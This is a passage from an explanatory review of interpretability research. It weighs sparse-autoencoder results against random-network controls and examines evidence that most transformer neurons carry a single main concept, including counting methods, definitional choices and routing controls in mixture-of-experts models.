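Not everything scored well on the test. In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance. Among small models, random ones also scored lower than trained ones. This is consistent with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, who found a difference between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

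The text probably explains this. Each token enters a random network as its own vector, and a rare word such as "serendipitous" is already sparse in the data. Heap and colleagues showed with toy networks that random weights can preserve this sparsity through the layers or even increase it. An SAE can then learn an element that responds to that one word, and a short description of the element will be correct.

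Such an element does carry a single concept, but not one that the network learned. Measuring how widely an element's activity spread over different tokens was a better way to separate trained networks from random ones. This spread increased in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the elements there represented something more abstract than a word, while elements in random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

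Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing beyond this in trained models, because their result concerns average scores, which can be equally high for trivial and interesting elements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to several other methods, including some that test causes. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing every explanation against a specific alternative, rather than only asking whether it looks plausible.

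### Jobs, modes and contributions

In autumn 2026, three groups of results suggested that researchers had given up on neurons too early. These results were about meaning, whereas the earlier result from Arora and colleagues was about sparsity.

Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks researchers misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

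According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to have several meanings acquired them one at a time. Cammarata calls this *recursive generalisation*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable originally, but 99 to 100% were after the architecture was improved, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than more neurons that responded to both cats and cars. This suggests that networks don't combine unrelated concepts because they run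 out of neurons.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. These suggest that about 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% aren't yet understood. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 10 and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often two such poles belong to the same neuron. A neuron's two poles can also have different jobs, so a neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would count as two poles with one job each.

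Tigges and colleagues instead trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given input and which later neurons use its output, then cluster these small circuits into *modes* and count them. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

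A network can still distinguish two concepts that activate the same neuron. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for both cats and cars, and a second has an activation of 1 for vehicles and 0 for everything else. A later neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5) gives 0 for a cat and 0.5 for a car. Its output separates the two, which a person couldn't do by looking at the first neuron alone.

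In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap look only at what a neuron adds to the model's running total. They note that this is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so a neuron can't add "cat" on one occasion and "car" on another. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

| Work | What it counts | What it asks | Result |
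|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Poles of neurons | How many jobs explain when it is active? | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Modes of each neuron | In how many ways does the model use it? | Most have one, or one that dominates |
| Shone and Dunlap | Single cases of a neuron contributing | Does it add two unrelated concepts at that moment? | Yes in about 1% or fewer |

These results can't be combined into one percentage. For example, the "John" neuron described earlier could have two functions if counted by its inputs, but has one if counted by its outputs. The number of modes it has would depend on whether the circuits around it in the two contexts are similar enough to fall into one cluster.

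The 1% figure also doesn't mean that neurons add exactly one concept in the other 99% of cases, since some contributions may have no readable concept. Shone and Dunlap translate a neuron's vector into words with the J-lens, a method that averages the effect of small changes in a layer over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and their improved version filters spurious words out of the results. Spurious words would make the rate of unrelated concepts look too high, while missed concepts would make it look too low.

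Shone and Dunlap also address the two other reasons for abandoning neurons. They found that a neuron's vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts depended on many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. If that is right, a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable, though a person would have more neurons to interpret.

None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running total that all layers share, but not in the feed-forward neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. Gemma3-27B has about 1.33 million feed-forward neurons that all write to the same 5,376 numbers, or 248 neurons per number. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would cause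 too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components and finds fewer active components than neurons.

This distinction resolves part of the dispute. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, where each number is a sum of contributions from many neurons. Such a number may well be uninterpretable even if every neuron that contributes to it has one meaning. SAEs could therefore be useful for the residual stream but unnecessary for the neurons.

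### How much depends on the definition

The 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations also cover other voyages and steam engines. A rater who reads only the passages that activate it most strongly would see one concept. With a lower cut-off, raters could disagree about whether it represents one concept with offshoots or three concepts. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that nearer 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

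Strong activations have the largest effect on the model on average, so it is fairly reasonable to examine them. But looking only at them may miss unrelated concepts, which may have been hidden in the weaker activations of the softmax linear units described earlier.

Raters also have to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could be one job or two. Automated tools can also split one job into several. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because it is also active when the next word is "boat", and the tool used only the text before the neuron became active. Cammarata advises against treating the percentage as precise and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

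Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining a neuron's role by its circuits and treating the similarity of its inputs as secondary. But clustering circuits into modes also requires deciding how similar two circuits must be to share a mode. A looser standard gives fewer modes, just as a looser definition of a concept gives a neuron fewer roles.

The evidence also comes from few models. Tigges and colleagues tested one. Cammarata reports similar findings for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to other work. testingthewaters argues that the choice of text may matter too, and Shone and Dunlap cite earlier findings that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. testingthewaters also proposes checking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt.

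### Controls for the neuron results

People easily find a theme in a handful of passages, so a claim that most neurons carry a single concept needs a comparison that could have shown otherwise. Cammarata has one for image networks. The original InceptionV1 architecture still produces messy late layers when retrained, so not everything is judged interpretable. For the language-model estimate, the natural control would be to audit an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B in the same way, since Heap and colleagues showed that an untrained model can easily yield tidy descriptions. The group inneratom-ai has announced an independent labelling study of the 90% claim.

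Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they add, without training on labelled examples. They generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Adding a neuron's vector to the model's activations changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This supports the claim that the neurons' descriptions carry information, because a neuron chosen by a wrong description should be a poor detector. It doesn't show that the typical neuron is as clear as the ones they chose.

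Another control accounts for the router in mixture-of-experts models. If the router sends an expert only ten different words out of a vocabulary of thousands, any neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on at most ten words, even if its weights are random. The neuron will look selective because the router has already narrowed its inputs.

inneratom-ai tested for this in two mixture-of-experts models. A neuron counted as selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. On the tokens that the router sent them, the expert neurons looked unusually selective. The group then sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from dividing the tokens into similar groups.

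inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The result may be different there, because that model's router depends much less on which word a token is. Tigges and colleagues do have a set of random directions as baselines for their analysis of modes. If neurons have fewer modes than random directions through the same expert, the router can't explain the difference, because both receive the same tokens. It could still explain why both have few.

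The check also measures selectivity for words, which isn't the same as having one meaning. A neuron that responds only to "Socrates" and "Los" is highly selective but has two meanings. A neuron with one meaning, such as a sarcasm detector, may be active on hundreds of words. Routing can't explain Cammarata's estimate of 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router.
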